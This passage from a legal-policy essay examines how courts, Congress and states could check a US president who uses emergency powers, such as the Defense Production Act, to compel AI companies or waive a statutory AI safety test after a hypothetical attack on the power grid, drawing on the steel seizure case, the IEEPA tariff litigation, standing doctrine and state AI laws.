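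The Defense Production Act has repeatedly come close to expiring. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) records an extension to September 30, 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), a draft of the stopgap funding bill, moved the date to December 11. Trump signed the final law on September 2, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) describes the many other programs Congress has to deal with by the same date.

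If the attack on the grid came the day after the act lapsed, the president would lose his easiest legal argument. The law firm Haynes Boone says agencies cannot issue new rated contracts during a lapse, although they can arguably place rated orders under existing ones. A lapse would not necessarily stop a determined president. Mehra notes that after the act expired before the 1991 Gulf War, President George H. W. Bush reproduced some of its provisions by executive order.

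### Three orders to an AI company

Jackson's categories give different answers for three orders that a president might issue after an attack on the grid.

| Order | Likely category | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Release a model before it passes a test that a statute requires | Forbidden | A waiver clause would make it authorized |
| Supply a model that the developer already sells | Authorized | Demanding a changed or unreleased model would weaken the president's case |
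| Take over a laboratory's computers | Silent or forbidden | Reserving part of the computing time might be authorized |

If the testing statute in the 72-hour case has no waiver clause, an order to release an untested model on day 7 falls in the third category, and the president would need a constitutional power that Congress cannot limit. His lawyers would therefore cite the Defense Production Act to argue that the order belongs in the first category.

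The main problem with their argument is that a priority order does not make an unlawful product lawful. A rated order for a new drug, for example, would not count as approval of the drug. The Institute for Law & AI notes that even during the COVID-19 pandemic, the government used priority orders to speed up production, not to regulate it. Courts also tend to favor a specific, recent statute over a general, older one. The Supreme Court's 2026 tariff ruling suggests that the Court will not readily read a sweeping power into general emergency language.

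None of this applies to the voluntary federal framework of 2026, because a developer that released its model early would break no statute.

If a developer already sells its model but refuses to serve the utilities, the president has a strong legal case for compelling it to do so. The Defense Production Act's definition of national defense includes protecting critical infrastructure, and the federal committee that coordinates use of the act has said that Title I covers responses to cyberattacks.

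The act would probably allow the order even on Mehra's narrow reading. He thinks recent presidents exceeded the act when they used it to keep meat-processing plants open and to relieve a shortage of baby formula, because those problems did not threaten the nation's defense. But he accepts that it covers attacks on physical and digital infrastructure with national consequences. Presidents Clinton and George W. Bush also set a precedent for helping a private utility in early 2001, when they used the act to make gas suppliers keep selling to Pacific Gas and Electric, a California company that seemed unlikely to be able to pay.

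The president's legal case weakens as he demands more of a company. After the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, Rozenshtein (2026) argued in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that Biden's use of the act makes it harder for a company to claim that the act does not cover AI at all, but does not make every demand lawful. The act is traditionally used to put the government's orders ahead of other customers' orders. An order for a model that the developer has never sold is harder to justify, since the regulations may allow the company to refuse.

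An order to remove safeguards is even harder to justify legally. The law firm Jones Walker, in an article on Mondaq, distinguishes compelling a company to provide its product from compelling it to change the product. Developers train much of a model's caution into the model itself, so removing that caution creates a different system, which may behave unpredictably. The firm thinks such an order raises questions under *Youngstown* and perhaps under the First Amendment, if a model's trained values count as expression.

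A developer might also refuse because it thinks the model is unsafe inside a utility's control systems. The regulations do not list this among the grounds for rejecting an order. But if Congress had required testing first, the developer could cite that statute, and the president would again fall into the third category.

An order to take over computers is the most like Truman's. Congress let the general requisition power expire in 1953, and a judge could read that as Congress either staying silent on the power or refusing it. Refusal seems harder to prove than it was in 1952, because Congress had voted down a specific proposal in 1947, whereas in 1953 it let a wartime power end as the war was ending.

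Part of the Selective Service Act that Truman chose not to use is still in force. It covers only goods for the armed forces, so it would not help a president who wanted computers on which to run an AI model for private utilities.

The president's better argument is that Title I lets him allocate "facilities". He could reserve most of a laboratory's computing time for defending the grid and leave the company's engineers in charge of the machines. The Institute for Law & AI says that no president has used the allocation power since the Cold War, perhaps partly because nobody is sure how far it extends. But Truman's order also left the steel companies' managers in place, so a judge might see little difference between reserving nearly all of a laboratory's computers and seizing them.

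The merger of rival companies' computing power in *AI 2027* goes further, because Title I does not obviously allow the government to transfer property permanently from one private owner to another.

Officials can also threaten to use the act without issuing an order. Attack of the Fanboy's *Did the Pentagon consider using the Defense Production Act* relays a Washington Post report from November 2026 that Pentagon leaders considered using the act to pressure the chipmaker Nvidia to bring back its chief executive, Jensen Huang. The act does not let the government choose a company's chief executive, but an official told the Post that the government could use it to force Nvidia to shift production to military projects, which might have cut the company's profits. A Pentagon official denied that the conversations took place. If the report is right, Jackson's categories would offer little protection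 against such pressure, because a court has no order to review when a company gives in to a threat.

### How far the case applies to AI

The steel companies were ideal plaintiffs because they were rich, they had lost control of their own property, and their lead lawyer, John W. Davis, had once run for president. The leading AI developers could also afford any lawyer they wanted, so an order to supply a model or hand over computers might well end up in court. But the developer in the 72-hour case wants to release its model, so it has little reason to challenge a waiver that takes nothing from it, and the people an accident might harm do not yet know who they are.

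Truman was also unusually weak politically. His approval rating had fallen to 22% in February 1952, and in March he announced he would not run again. Rehnquist later wrote that public opinion had turned against the government during the case and that this considerably influenced the Court. The justices might have deferred more to a popular president, especially in the first week of a blackout.

The third difference is that Truman was trying to settle a wage dispute at home, although he connected it to a war abroad. Jackson wrote that he would give a president the widest latitude to command military force against the outside world, but not when the president turned it inward over a labor dispute. The attack on the grid comes from abroad, but the testing law governs an American company and the model would run inside American utilities. A court could reasonably emphasize either the foreign attack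 or the domestic setting. The president's case would be stronger if the military operated the model.

The remedy would also be less useful, because utilities might not be able to return every copy of an AI model, whereas Truman could return the mills within hours. The government argued in 1952 that the companies could claim compensation later. Black doubted that they could recover it for an unlawful seizure and thought the damage would be hard to measure. Both concerns would be at least as serious for a developer forced to hand over its most valuable model.

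### Did law or politics stop Truman?

The steel seizure case supports the view that law can constrain a president in an emergency. Truman thought he was right and had control of the mills, but he gave them up on the day he lost in the Supreme Court, even though he expected a strike that he believed would endanger soldiers in Korea. When Congress then refused him the power to seize the mills, he did not try again under another legal theory. Schmitt's theory has trouble explaining this. A Schmittian could answer that a threatened steel shortage was not a true exception, but Truman's lawyers had described it as an impending national catastrophe.

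The political explanation, which fits Posner and Vermeule's theory, is that the Court restrained Truman because he was already weak. On this reading, the justices knew that an unpopular president could not defy them without risking impeachment. Roosevelt had seized plants before and during the Second World War, sometimes on doubtful authority, and no court made him give them back.

But it took the Court's ruling, not just political weakness, to make Truman return the mills. He had kept them for eight weeks despite hostile newspapers and a skeptical public, while Congress, which he had told about the seizure twice, took no action. Public opinion may well have made the justices bolder, but they still needed a legal reason to rule against him, and Congress's 1947 vote helped provide one.

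Politics better explains why Truman took the legal risk. He could have used Taft-Hartley, but unions hated the act and were among his most important supporters. A president facing a blackout might likewise ignore a lawful but slower waiver procedure if using it meant admitting that the AI model had not passed its safety test.

Neither reading does much to make courts act faster. Truman lost the most famous case of its kind, but he held the steel mills almost continuously for 55 days. In the 72-hour scenario, a president who lost just as quickly would have had the model in use for more than seven weeks.

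## How quickly courts and legislatures check emergency measures

Truman held the steel mills for 55 days. Donald Trump collected his emergency tariffs for more than a year before the Supreme Court struck them down in February 2026. But judges have stopped other emergency measures within a day, so slow courts only partly explain why some measures last so long.

### The tariff case

In 2025 Trump declared emergencies over two foreign threats, the flow of illegal drugs and large trade deficits, and relied on IEEPA to tax imports. According to the Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), he responded to the drugs with a 25% duty on most Canadian and Mexican goods and 10% on most Chinese goods. He responded to the deficits with a duty of at least 10% on goods from every trading partner. He then changed the rates repeatedly, and in April he raised one of the duties on Chinese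 goods from 34% to 84% and, the next day, to 125%.

The Court of International Trade ruled for five small businesses and 12 states on May 28, 2025, 56 days after Trump announced the worldwide tariffs. A district court in Washington ruled for two other small businesses the next day. Judges put both rulings on hold during the appeals, so the tariffs stayed in effect. Importers kept paying them even after an appeals court ruled against Trump in August.

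The Supreme Court also moved slowly. SCOTUSblog's record of the case shows that the justices refused on June 20 to speed up their review and agreed on September 9 to hear the dispute. They ruled 6–3 against Trump on February 20, 2026. The ruling came 324 days after he announced the worldwide tariffs and, by the dates in BDO's *United States Supreme Court Reins in IEEPA Tariff Authority*, 381 days after the drug tariffs began.

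Trump's lawyers conceded that a president has no inherent power to impose tariffs in peacetime, so they could not rely on inherent power as Truman's lawyers had. Their case depended on IEEPA, which lets the president "regulate" imports. Six justices held that the power to regulate imports does not include the power to tax them. None of the nine actions IEEPA lists is raising revenue, and the government could not name another statute in which a power to regulate included a power to tax. IEEPA also covers exports, which the Constitution forbids Congress to tax, so Trump's reading would have made part of the act unconstitutional.

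Chief Justice John Roberts gave a further reason, which only Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined. Under the major questions doctrine, an executive that claims a power of great economic or political importance must show that Congress clearly granted it. Roberts refused to make an exception for emergency statutes. Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson thought an ordinary reading of the act was enough.

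Brett Kavanaugh, joined in dissent by Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, argued that tariffs were a familiar way to regulate imports and that the doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs. He counted six justices who apparently would not apply it there, including three who do not accept it at all.

Both sides quoted Robert Jackson's opinion in *Youngstown*. Roberts cited its warning that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". Kavanaugh relied on a footnote in which Jackson said Congress may give the president much broader powers over external affairs than over internal ones. A president who waived an AI safety test after a foreign attack would probably cite the footnote, and his opponents would cite the warning.

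The major questions doctrine might not help those opponents much, because excusing one AI model from one test is far less significant than imposing tariffs that the government valued in trillions of dollars. An ordinary reading of the statute would help them more. If the statute lists emergency powers and cancelling a safety test is not among them, it probably does not grant that power.

Even an explicit waiver clause has limits. Biden's student loan plan relied on a statute that let the Secretary of Education "waive or modify" loan rules in an emergency, but the Supreme Court ruled that the statute did not authorize canceling $430 billion of debt. A president who used a similar clause to waive testing for one AI model would have a much stronger legal case than one who used it to end testing altogether.

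### The replacement tariff

Truman had accepted his defeat, but Trump turned to another statute. On the evening of the ruling, he imposed a 10% tariff on imports under Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, according to Steptoe's *US Supreme Court Strikes Down IEEPA Tariffs*. That section allows tariffs of up to 15% for up to 150 days when the country has a serious balance-of-payments problem. Mondaq's *The CIT Strikes Again* points out that some of the businesses that had just beaten him had named Section 122 in court as a proper alternative.

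Twenty-four states and two importers sued, and the trade court ruled 2–1 against this tariff too on May 7, 2026. Thompson Coburn, a law firm, notes that the judges went further than in the IEEPA cases by examining whether the facts Trump cited met the statute's conditions, as well as whether the statute allowed tariffs. But the order protected only the importers named in the suit, according to Troutman's *CIT Narrows Executive Tariff Authority, Invalidates Section 122 'Bridge' Tariffs* (2026). The government appealed on May 8.

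The tariff was due to expire on July 24 unless Congress extended it. Officials had already opened investigations under another part of the Trade Act, and Mondaq's *US Court of International Trade Invalidates the Administration's Section 122 Tariffs* predicted that they would finish in time for new tariffs to replace it. A president can therefore lose in the Supreme Court and still keep much of his policy by relying on another statute. If a court rejected an AI waiver based on the Defense Production Act, he could sign another under a different law the same day, and the challengers would have to bring a new case.

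### Delays for six emergency measures

The table counts days from the announcement or publication of each measure. A "block" is any court order against a measure, even a partial one or one that a higher court soon suspended.

| Measure | Date | Days to first block | What happened to that block | Days to Supreme Court ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on travel from seven mostly Muslim countries | January 27, 2017 | 1 | Covered people already arriving; a wider block followed on day 7 | 515; upheld a later version |
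| Renewed ban on evictions during COVID-19 | August 3, 2021 | 23 | Lasted | 23; ended the ban |
| Vaccine-or-test rule for large employers | November 5, 2021 | 1 | Another court lifted it after 41 days | 69; blocked the rule |
| Student loan cancellation | August 24, 2022 | 58 | Lasted | 310; struck down |
| Worldwide tariffs under IEEPA | April 2, 2025 | 56 | Suspended the next day | 324; struck down |
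| Section 122 tariff | February 20, 2026 | 76 | Covered named importers only; appealed | None by the time of the May appeal |

In two of the six cases, a court acted within 72 hours. The night after Trump signed the travel ban, a judge in Brooklyn barred the government from deporting people who had landed with valid visas. An appeals court halted the vaccine rule a day after its publication. So a judge could rule on an AI waiver between day 4 and day 7. A final ruling in that time is much less likely, since the fastest Supreme Court ruling in the table took 23 days.

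Those 23 days make the Court look faster than it was. The government had first banned evictions in September 2020, and the justices had already considered the ban in June 2021, so they knew the arguments when the renewal reached them. The table also overstates how quickly courts act in general, because it includes only measures that a court blocked, and many emergency measures are never blocked.

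An early court order is most useful when a measure takes effect after a delay. Employers had a month before their first deadline under the vaccine rule, and the government had not yet cancelled any loans, so the courts could prevent the main effects of both measures. The travel ban applied immediately, and travelers were stuck in airports before any judge had reviewed it.

Even a judge who acts on the first day can be too late. In March 2025 Trump invoked the Alien Enemies Act of 1798 to deport Venezuelans he accused of belonging to a gang. A judge ordered a halt on the day the government published the proclamation, but planes already in the air flew on to El Salvador. The Supreme Court lifted the judge's order the next month because the detainees had sued in the wrong court. If the government waived safety checks on an AI model, a court order would likewise come too late once the utilities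 had their copies.

Before issuing an emergency order, a judge who hears the case in time must weigh the harm on each side and the public interest, as well as consider whether the waiver is legal. Those other factors decided a dispute over Navy sonar. In January 2008 a White House council cited "emergency circumstances" to let the Navy keep training with sonar before finishing an environmental review. A district judge rejected the claim of an emergency 20 days later. But that November the Supreme Court lifted the restrictions the Navy was contesting, because it thought the need for training outweighed the possible harm to whales and other marine mammals. It did not decide whether there had been an emergency.

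That case is the closest of these to a waived AI test, because the Navy wanted to proceed before a required review was complete. With several states without power, the public interest would favor the president more strongly than it favored the Navy. A judge might think the waiver is illegal and still refuse to stop it before day 7.

### Nationwide orders after *Trump v. CASA*

On day 7, a judge in Seattle suspended most of the travel ban for everyone it affected. The Supreme Court restricted such orders in *Trump v. CASA* (June 2025), a case about Trump's attempt to deny citizenship to some children born in the United States. It held 6–3 that federal courts probably lack the power to issue universal injunctions, which bar the government from applying a policy to anyone. A judge may give complete relief to the people who sued, but no more.

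The *CASA* ruling left open two ways to win broader protection. One is a class action, in which one person sues on behalf of a class of people in the same position. Thirteen days after the ruling, a judge in New Hampshire used a class action to block the citizenship order for all the children in the class. The other is the Administrative Procedure Act, because the justices did not decide whether it still lets courts set aside an agency's action for everybody.

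In the 72-hour case, suppose a town had the right to sue and a judge agreed with it. After *CASA*, the judge might stop only the town's utility from using the AI model, while the others went ahead. The town could argue that the utilities share one grid, so an accident anywhere could cut off its power and only a wider order would protect it. The argument is reasonable, but the judge would have to accept it within hours.

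Who signs the waiver could also determine how far a ruling reaches. A court might be able to set aside the Secretary of Energy's waiver for every utility under the Administrative Procedure Act, but that act does not cover the president, so the president has a reason to sign the waiver himself.

### Why Congress rarely ends an emergency

Congress lost its power to end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which does not need the president's signature, because of the Supreme Court's ruling in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Jagdish Chadha had overstayed a student visa, and the Justice Department let him remain. The House of Representatives then voted on its own to have him deported, as immigration law allowed. The Court ruled that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure through both houses and sending it to the president to sign or veto.

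By that reasoning, a concurrent resolution could not end an emergency either. In 1985 Congress amended the National Emergencies Act to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto, so Congress needs two-thirds of both houses to end an emergency against the president's wishes.

Legislators can find a simple majority fairly quickly. Trump declared an emergency at the southern border in 2019, and both houses voted within 27 days to end it. Twelve Republican senators voted with the majority. Trump vetoed the resolution the next day. The House then voted 248–181 to override the veto, 38 votes short of the required two-thirds. Congress tried again that autumn and failed in the same way.

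In 2023 a joint resolution ended an emergency for the first time. The COVID-19 emergency was three years old by then, and President Biden, who signed the resolution, had already planned to end it a month later.

Majorities can also block a vote. The act gives a committee 15 days to consider a resolution and the full house three more days to vote, then gives the other house the same time. A resolution can therefore take up to 36 days to reach the president, which is far too slow for the grid. In 2025 House leaders removed these deadlines for the tariff emergencies by passing a rule under which the days did not count. The Senate voted 51–47 in October to end the emergency behind the worldwide tariffs, but the vote had no effect on the tariffs.

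Gorsuch cited this imbalance in the tariff case. He wrote that if a court reads a new power into a doubtful statute, Congress may find it "almost impossible" to take that power back, because any president has a reason to veto a bill that does so. He concluded that judges should demand clear authority at the start. Kavanaugh answered that Congress has taken powers back before and that its control of spending gives it the advantage. His answer is weaker for AI testing, because a waiver needs no funding, so Congress would have to attach its demand to another bill that the president needed.

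State legislatures have sometimes gone further, though too late to affect the crisis at hand. Schwab (2026) recounts in *Gubernatorial Emergency Powers* that all fifty governors took sweeping emergency measures during the pandemic, and that many legislatures afterwards stripped governors of powers that had built up over generations. Schwab thinks this was a shortsighted overcorrection. If Congress reacted the same way to a bad AI release, its law would bind the next president rather than the one who signed the waiver.

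### Studies of courts in war and in the pandemic

Famous cases may be a poor guide to how courts usually behave. In *The Supreme Court During Crisis*, Epstein, Ho and colleagues (2005) tested the common belief that judges give way to the government in wartime. They examined every civil rights and civil liberties case the Supreme Court decided over about sixty years and estimated how much war and other international crises changed the results.

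Epstein and colleagues found that the justices were substantially more likely to curtail rights during a crisis, but only in cases unrelated to it. They found no evidence that war affected decisions in the cases most closely related to the war. They suggest that in those cases the justices stop weighing rights against security and instead check whether Congress and the president followed the proper process. The steel and tariff rulings both fit this account, since both depended on what Congress had authorized.

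If they are right, Schmitt's theory fails in disputes about the emergency itself, where it should do best. The finding is also a problem for Posner and Vermeule, who expect judges to defer most when security is directly at stake. But it is not conclusive, because cases directly about a war are probably a small share of the total, and a moderate shift in them could easily go unnoticed. Presidents do win somewhat more often in wartime. In cases from 1933 to 2007 that involved the federal government, the justices were roughly 8 percentage points more likely to side with the president during major wars than in peacetime.

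The study also covers only how the Court rules, not how soon. The mood of a crisis may have passed by the time a case arrives. Levey (2013) found that the Court became more conservative in civil liberties and criminal cases after the September 11 attacks, but only in its 2001 and 2002 terms. A challenge to an AI waiver might reach the justices a year after the blackout, when they are calmer. They would then ask whether Congress had allowed the waiver, and a clear clause in the testing law would largely answer that question.

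The best evidence against an unbound executive comes from the pandemic. In *The Bound Executive*, Ginsburg and Versteeg (2020) surveyed more than a hundred countries during the pandemic's first months. For each, they recorded the legal basis of the government's response, whether courts and the legislature oversaw it, and whether regional or local governments resisted.

Ginsburg and Versteeg found examples of all three kinds of check. Some courts insisted that governments follow the correct procedure for declaring an emergency, some weighed restrictions on rights against public health, and some ordered governments to do more against the virus. Legislatures supervised the executive and in many countries passed new laws. Ginsburg and Versteeg conclude that emergency government in 2020 was closer to James Madison's system of checks and balances than to Schmitt's theory. Their survey is also evidence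 against Posner and Vermeule's view that courts and legislatures will offer little resistance in any grave crisis. In March 2020, Posner had predicted that they would offer little resistance in the United States.

He was partly right about the early months. *Emergency Powers During a Viral Pandemic* describes American courts as deferential in the spring of 2020 and much more demanding by the spring of 2021. Weiss (2021), in *Binding the Bound*, adds that American state laws give governors nearly all the power to make emergency rules. A country can therefore be classed as having active courts even if its executive acted alone in the first weeks, which are the ones that matter for a waiver of AI safety checks.

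Ginsburg and Versteeg argue that a pandemic restrains the executive because the crisis moves slowly, no single office has all the information, and the central government needs local governments to carry out its plans. They expect fewer restraints in a national security crisis, the kind of emergency that most earlier theories describe.

The attack on the grid has features of both. It comes from a foreign state and moves fast, which favors the president. But he needs the utilities to install the AI model, and cities or states run some of them, so local governments could resist him as they did in the pandemic.

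## Who could challenge a waived AI safety gate in court

Judges can act within a day, but only if someone with a right to sue asks them to. When a president orders a company to do something, the company can sue because the order burdens it, as the steel companies did in 1952. A waiver lifts a burden. In the 72-hour case, the developer gets what it wants, so anyone else who objects has to show a judge how the waiver hurts them. If few people can do that, legal friction should slow orders that compel companies much more than it slows waivers.

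### Standing to sue

A plaintiff in federal court needs standing, which the Supreme Court defined in *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992). She must have a concrete injury that is actual or imminent, the defendant's conduct must have caused it, and a court order must be likely to remedy it.

Congress had required federal agencies to consult wildlife officials about projects that might harm endangered species, and the Interior Department came close to waiving that requirement for projects abroad by deciding that it didn't cover them. Two members of a conservation group said they had visited affected habitats in Egypt and Sri Lanka and hoped to return. The Court ruled against them because they had no definite plans to go. It added that standing is "substantially more difficult" to establish for someone the government is not regulating, which makes it harder to challenge a waiver than an order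 to act.

In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups feared that the government would intercept their calls to contacts abroad. The Court held 5–4 that a threatened injury gives standing only if it is "certainly impending", and that the plaintiffs could not create standing by spending money to avoid surveillance they could not prove.

*FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024) is closer to a waived AI safety gate, because the Food and Drug Administration had relaxed safety conditions on the abortion pill mifepristone. Doctors who opposed abortion and did not prescribe the drug sued, arguing that they might have to treat patients it harmed. The justices unanimously found this too speculative to let them sue. They also rejected the argument that somebody must be able to sue.

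An AI safety group that objected to the waiver would be in much the same position as those doctors. Neither its belief that the model is dangerous nor the money it spends on saying so counts as an injury.

The group would have a better chance with a member who lives beside a power station that will use the model. A footnote in *Lujan* says that someone living next to a proposed dam can challenge the government's failure to study its environmental effects, without proving that the study would have stopped the dam. A skipped safety evaluation is similar. But the neighbor still has to show that the model puts her in danger, and the federal appeals court in Washington has asked for a substantial probability of harm in product safety cases. The evaluation that the president cut short would have been her best evidence.

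### When the government simply does not enforce

*Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) makes it hard to challenge an agency that waives a safety check without a formal order, by simply not enforcing it. Death row prisoners asked the Food and Drug Administration to stop states from carrying out lethal injections with drugs it had never approved for that purpose. The agency refused, and the Supreme Court held that courts should presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. The Court reasoned that an agency has to choose how to use its staff and money, and that it usually coerces nobody when it does nothing.

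Congress can overcome the presumption by writing a statute that tells the agency when it must act. The Court also left open whether courts could review an agency's general policy of abandoning its duties. Excusing one model during a blackout is not such a policy. If the developer released the model on day 7 and the Department of Energy imposed no fine, a challenger would probably fail under *Heckler* even if she had standing. Officials therefore have a reason to avoid signing a waiver.

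### Four possible plaintiffs in the 72-hour case

A rival company probably has the best claim to standing. Courts have long accepted that a business is injured when the government lifts a restriction on its competitor, and a rival whose own model spent 30 days in testing could claim that injury. It would also have to show that the testing law protects interests like its own, and judges have turned away companies that wanted stricter safety rules for others mainly to win business. The larger problem is that few companies would want to be seen delaying the repair of the grid, and most would rather have the same waiver for their own models.

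A state can sue if the waiver costs it money, even if the waiver only relieves others of a burden. Missouri had standing to challenge Biden's student loan relief plan because a loan company the state had created would have lost about $44 million a year in fees. But a week before that ruling, in *United States v. Texas* (2023), the Court held 8–1 that two states could not challenge a federal policy of making fewer immigration arrests, even though it cost them money. A state that ran its own utility might therefore be able to challenge a signed waiver if an accident elsewhere on the grid threatened its equipment, but it would have much less chance of challenging a quiet decision not to enforce the safety check.

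An advocacy group can sue on behalf of a member who has standing, so it would need to find a member who lives beside the power station, probably by day 6.

Federal law protects an evaluator who refuses an order that would require her to break the law, so she could challenge her dismissal if her agency fired her for not signing a false certificate. That case would take months and would be about her job rather than the waiver. She might matter more as a witness, since she could tell a judge what the unfinished tests had already found.

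### The Clean Air Act exemptions

The best real test of the argument comes from air pollution. One clause of the Clean Air Act lets the president exempt a facility from limits on toxic pollutants for up to two years at a time. He must determine that the technology to meet the limit is not available and that the exemption serves national security. No president had used the clause in 55 years, according to *Challenging Toxic Air Exemptions* (Just Security, 2026), by a lawyer for the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), one of the groups now suing. In March 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told companies they could ask for an exemption by email. Lipton and Joselow (2026), in *How Trump Gave the Worst Polluters a Free Pass*, counted 202 exempted facilities in 39 states and Puerto Rico by late October 2026.

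The companies had no reason to sue. The docket in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Air Alliance Houston v. Trump* shows that one of them, the power plant owner Talen Montana, joined the first case on the government's side. Instead, environmental and community groups brought five suits in Washington. Twelve states filed a brief supporting the groups in the first case but did not join as plaintiffs.

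Standing was a smaller obstacle than the argument predicts. In the case about 50 chemical plants, the *Government Motion to Dismiss* (2026) disputed the groups' standing for 39 of them. The groups then submitted sworn statements from members who lived near more of the plants. By May, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Defendants’ Reply Memorandum in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2026) disputed only 25. The government argued that pollution in Louisiana does not injure a member near a plant in Michigan, so the groups had to name a victim for each plant.

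Its main argument was that the courts could not review the exemptions at all, whoever sued. The brief makes this case in several steps:

- The Clean Air Act sets out in detail which decisions a court may review, and the president's exemptions are not among them. Congress asked only for a report on each one.
- A court cannot order the president to withdraw a decision that the law leaves to his discretion.
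- The groups cannot sue the EPA in his place, because the exemptions take effect without any action by the agency. Even if a judge struck them down, *Heckler* would prevent him from making the EPA enforce the limits.
- If a court could review the exemptions, it could ask only whether the president had plainly defied a specific prohibition. Whether the technology really was unavailable would be for him to decide.

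The brief also says that an exemption "restricts the rights of no one". A president's lawyers could say nearly the same about waiving an AI safety test.

The groups reply that a president who exceeds a statute acts without authority, and that courts stopped officials from doing so long before Congress wrote any general law on judicial review. The facts strongly support them. As the Just Security article recounts, the EPA found in October 2025 that plants making coke, a fuel for steel furnaces, would not have significant immediate difficulty meeting their new limits. Six weeks later, Trump determined that the technology to meet them was not available and exempted the whole industry. If judges cannot review the basis for a determination like that, the two conditions in the clause hardly limit the president.

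As of autumn 2026, no court seems to have ruled on whether the exemptions are lawful. A judge put the coal case on hold in September 2025, less than three months after the groups filed it, because the EPA planned to repeal the underlying rule. In November he refused to reopen it. NRDC's *Air Alliance Houston et al. v. Donald Trump et al* lists a March 2026 consent motion to keep the case on hold. The EPA has since repealed the rule, according to KBIA's *Communities worry for their health after Trump weakens pollution limits* (2026), so the plants may never have to meet it. The other four cases were still undecided in August. Chemical Processing's *Trump Grants Two-Year EPA Regulatory Relief for Certain Chemical Manufacturers* (2026) reports that Trump signed a further exemption for chemical manufacturers on July 13.

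These waivers have met little resistance, even though the pollution is continuous and millions of people live nearby. An untested AI model creates only a risk of an accident, so people challenging a waiver for it would have more difficulty establishing standing. They would also face the same arguments about judicial review.

### A compulsory order that the company did not fight

The other half of the argument is that when the government compels a company to act, someone immediately has grounds to sue. In May 2025 the Department of Energy used an emergency clause of the Federal Power Act to keep the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan open, days before its owner planned to close it. On September 11, 2026, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the department had exceeded its authority. Judge Cornelia Pillard called the clause "essentially a narrow, last-resort backstop", according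 to Grist's *A federal judge just told Trump there's no ‘emergency'*.

The challengers were environmental groups and states, including Michigan, Illinois and Minnesota. The utility had lost control over its own plant, but it was asking to recover $259 million in costs from customers in 11 states. A company that can pass on the cost of an order, or fears the government more than the cost, may obey rather than sue. An AI developer with large federal contracts might do the same.

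The Campbell challengers got a ruling mainly because the Federal Power Act lets parties harmed by an order ask an appeals court to review it, and because a cabinet secretary had signed this one. The Clean Air Act, by contrast, gives the exemption power to the president and does not mention review. The asymmetry therefore depends on how Congress writes the law as well as on who gets hurt. Even the Campbell ruling took about 16 months, and the plant ran throughout.

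Congress could give opponents of an AI waiver a similar route by stating in the testing law who may challenge one. It could also let private citizens sue a developer that skips a test. The Clean Air Act lets citizens sue polluters, and in October 2026 a judge refused to let the administration end a suit that the civil rights group NAACP had brought under it against the AI company SpaceXAI over its smokestacks (Planetizen's *Trump does not have free reign to dismiss Clean Air Act violations* (2026)). Such a clause helps most when officials quietly decline to enforce the law. It would help less if the president signed a valid waiver, because the developer would then have broken no law. Citizens would also still need standing, as the plaintiffs in *Lujan* did even though they sued under a law that allowed anyone to sue.

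### State AI laws and governors

State law is a separate obstacle because a state can enforce its own law against the developer in its own courts, without suing the president. The president cannot waive California's SB 53, Illinois's SB 315, or New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027.

Congress can expressly preempt such state laws. A court can also find a state law preempted if it conflicts with a federal one, usually because nobody could obey both or because the state law obstructs what Congress intended. An agency's regulation can preempt state law if Congress gave the agency that power, but an executive order that no statute authorizes cannot.

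A valid order under the Defense Production Act would override a state law only where the two conflicted. SB 53 would rarely conflict with such an order, because the developer could publish the report SB 53 requires and still supply the utilities on day 7. If the developer published nothing, the state attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which a leading AI company could easily pay.

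When a federal agency attacks state law directly, the state is a strong plaintiff. In 2026, California won a temporary order against the EPA's attempt to undo approvals for state vehicle standards stricter than the federal ones, according to Random Lengths News' *Court Stops Trump’s EPA From Trying To Kill California’s Clean Air Regulations* (2026). The judge's central point was that the EPA wanted to treat the approvals as rules so that Congress could reject them, even though the approvals themselves stated that they were not rules.

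Governors can do some of what the president cannot. Their emergency laws differ a good deal:

| State and AI law | What the governor may suspend | How long |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Any regulatory statute, if strict compliance would hinder the response | No fixed limit; the legislature can end the emergency |
| New York, RAISE Act | Parts of any statute, if compliance would hinder the response | 30 days, renewable; the legislature can end it |
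| Illinois, SB 315 | Agency rules, and statutes on how the state conducts its own business | 30 days from the disaster proclamation |

California's governor could probably suspend SB 53 within hours if the blackout reached California, since state law counts a sudden and severe energy shortage as grounds for an emergency. If the power failed only in other states, his authority would be doubtful. The governor of Illinois could suspend agency rules but probably not the duties that SB 315 places on private developers. In each state the president would need the cooperation of the governor, who might belong to the other party and ask for something in return.

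State courts also don't have to follow *Lujan*. California courts, for example, sometimes let citizens who haven't shown a personal injury sue to make officials perform a public duty. A governor's waiver might therefore be easier to challenge than a president's.

### Challenges under the EU AI Act

Only other member states and the European Commission can object to a regulator's permission under Article 46. Anyone else with grounds to think someone has broken the Act can complain to the regulator, but in this case the regulator itself granted the permission. A private challenger would usually have to go to a national court, and the rules on who may sue vary by country. German courts generally require plaintiffs to claim that their own legal rights were violated, while French courts accept a broader range of interests.

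If the Commission upheld the permission, a member state could challenge that decision in the EU's courts without having to show that the decision affected it. A private person would normally have to show that the decision concerned her directly and individually, and an electricity company's customers would almost certainly fail that test.

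## Evidence on how long emergency powers last

In November 1979, during the hostage crisis in Tehran, President Jimmy Carter declared a national emergency and froze Iranian government property. Iran freed the hostages in January 1981, but every president since has renewed the emergency. As Little (2025) points out, the United States has therefore been under at least one declared emergency since 1979.

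Counts of emergencies, which look like strong support for the ratchet thesis, have to be read alongside the history of particular powers. A president can renew an emergency for decades and do very little with it, and a legislature can end one but write its powers into ordinary law.

### How many emergencies are in force

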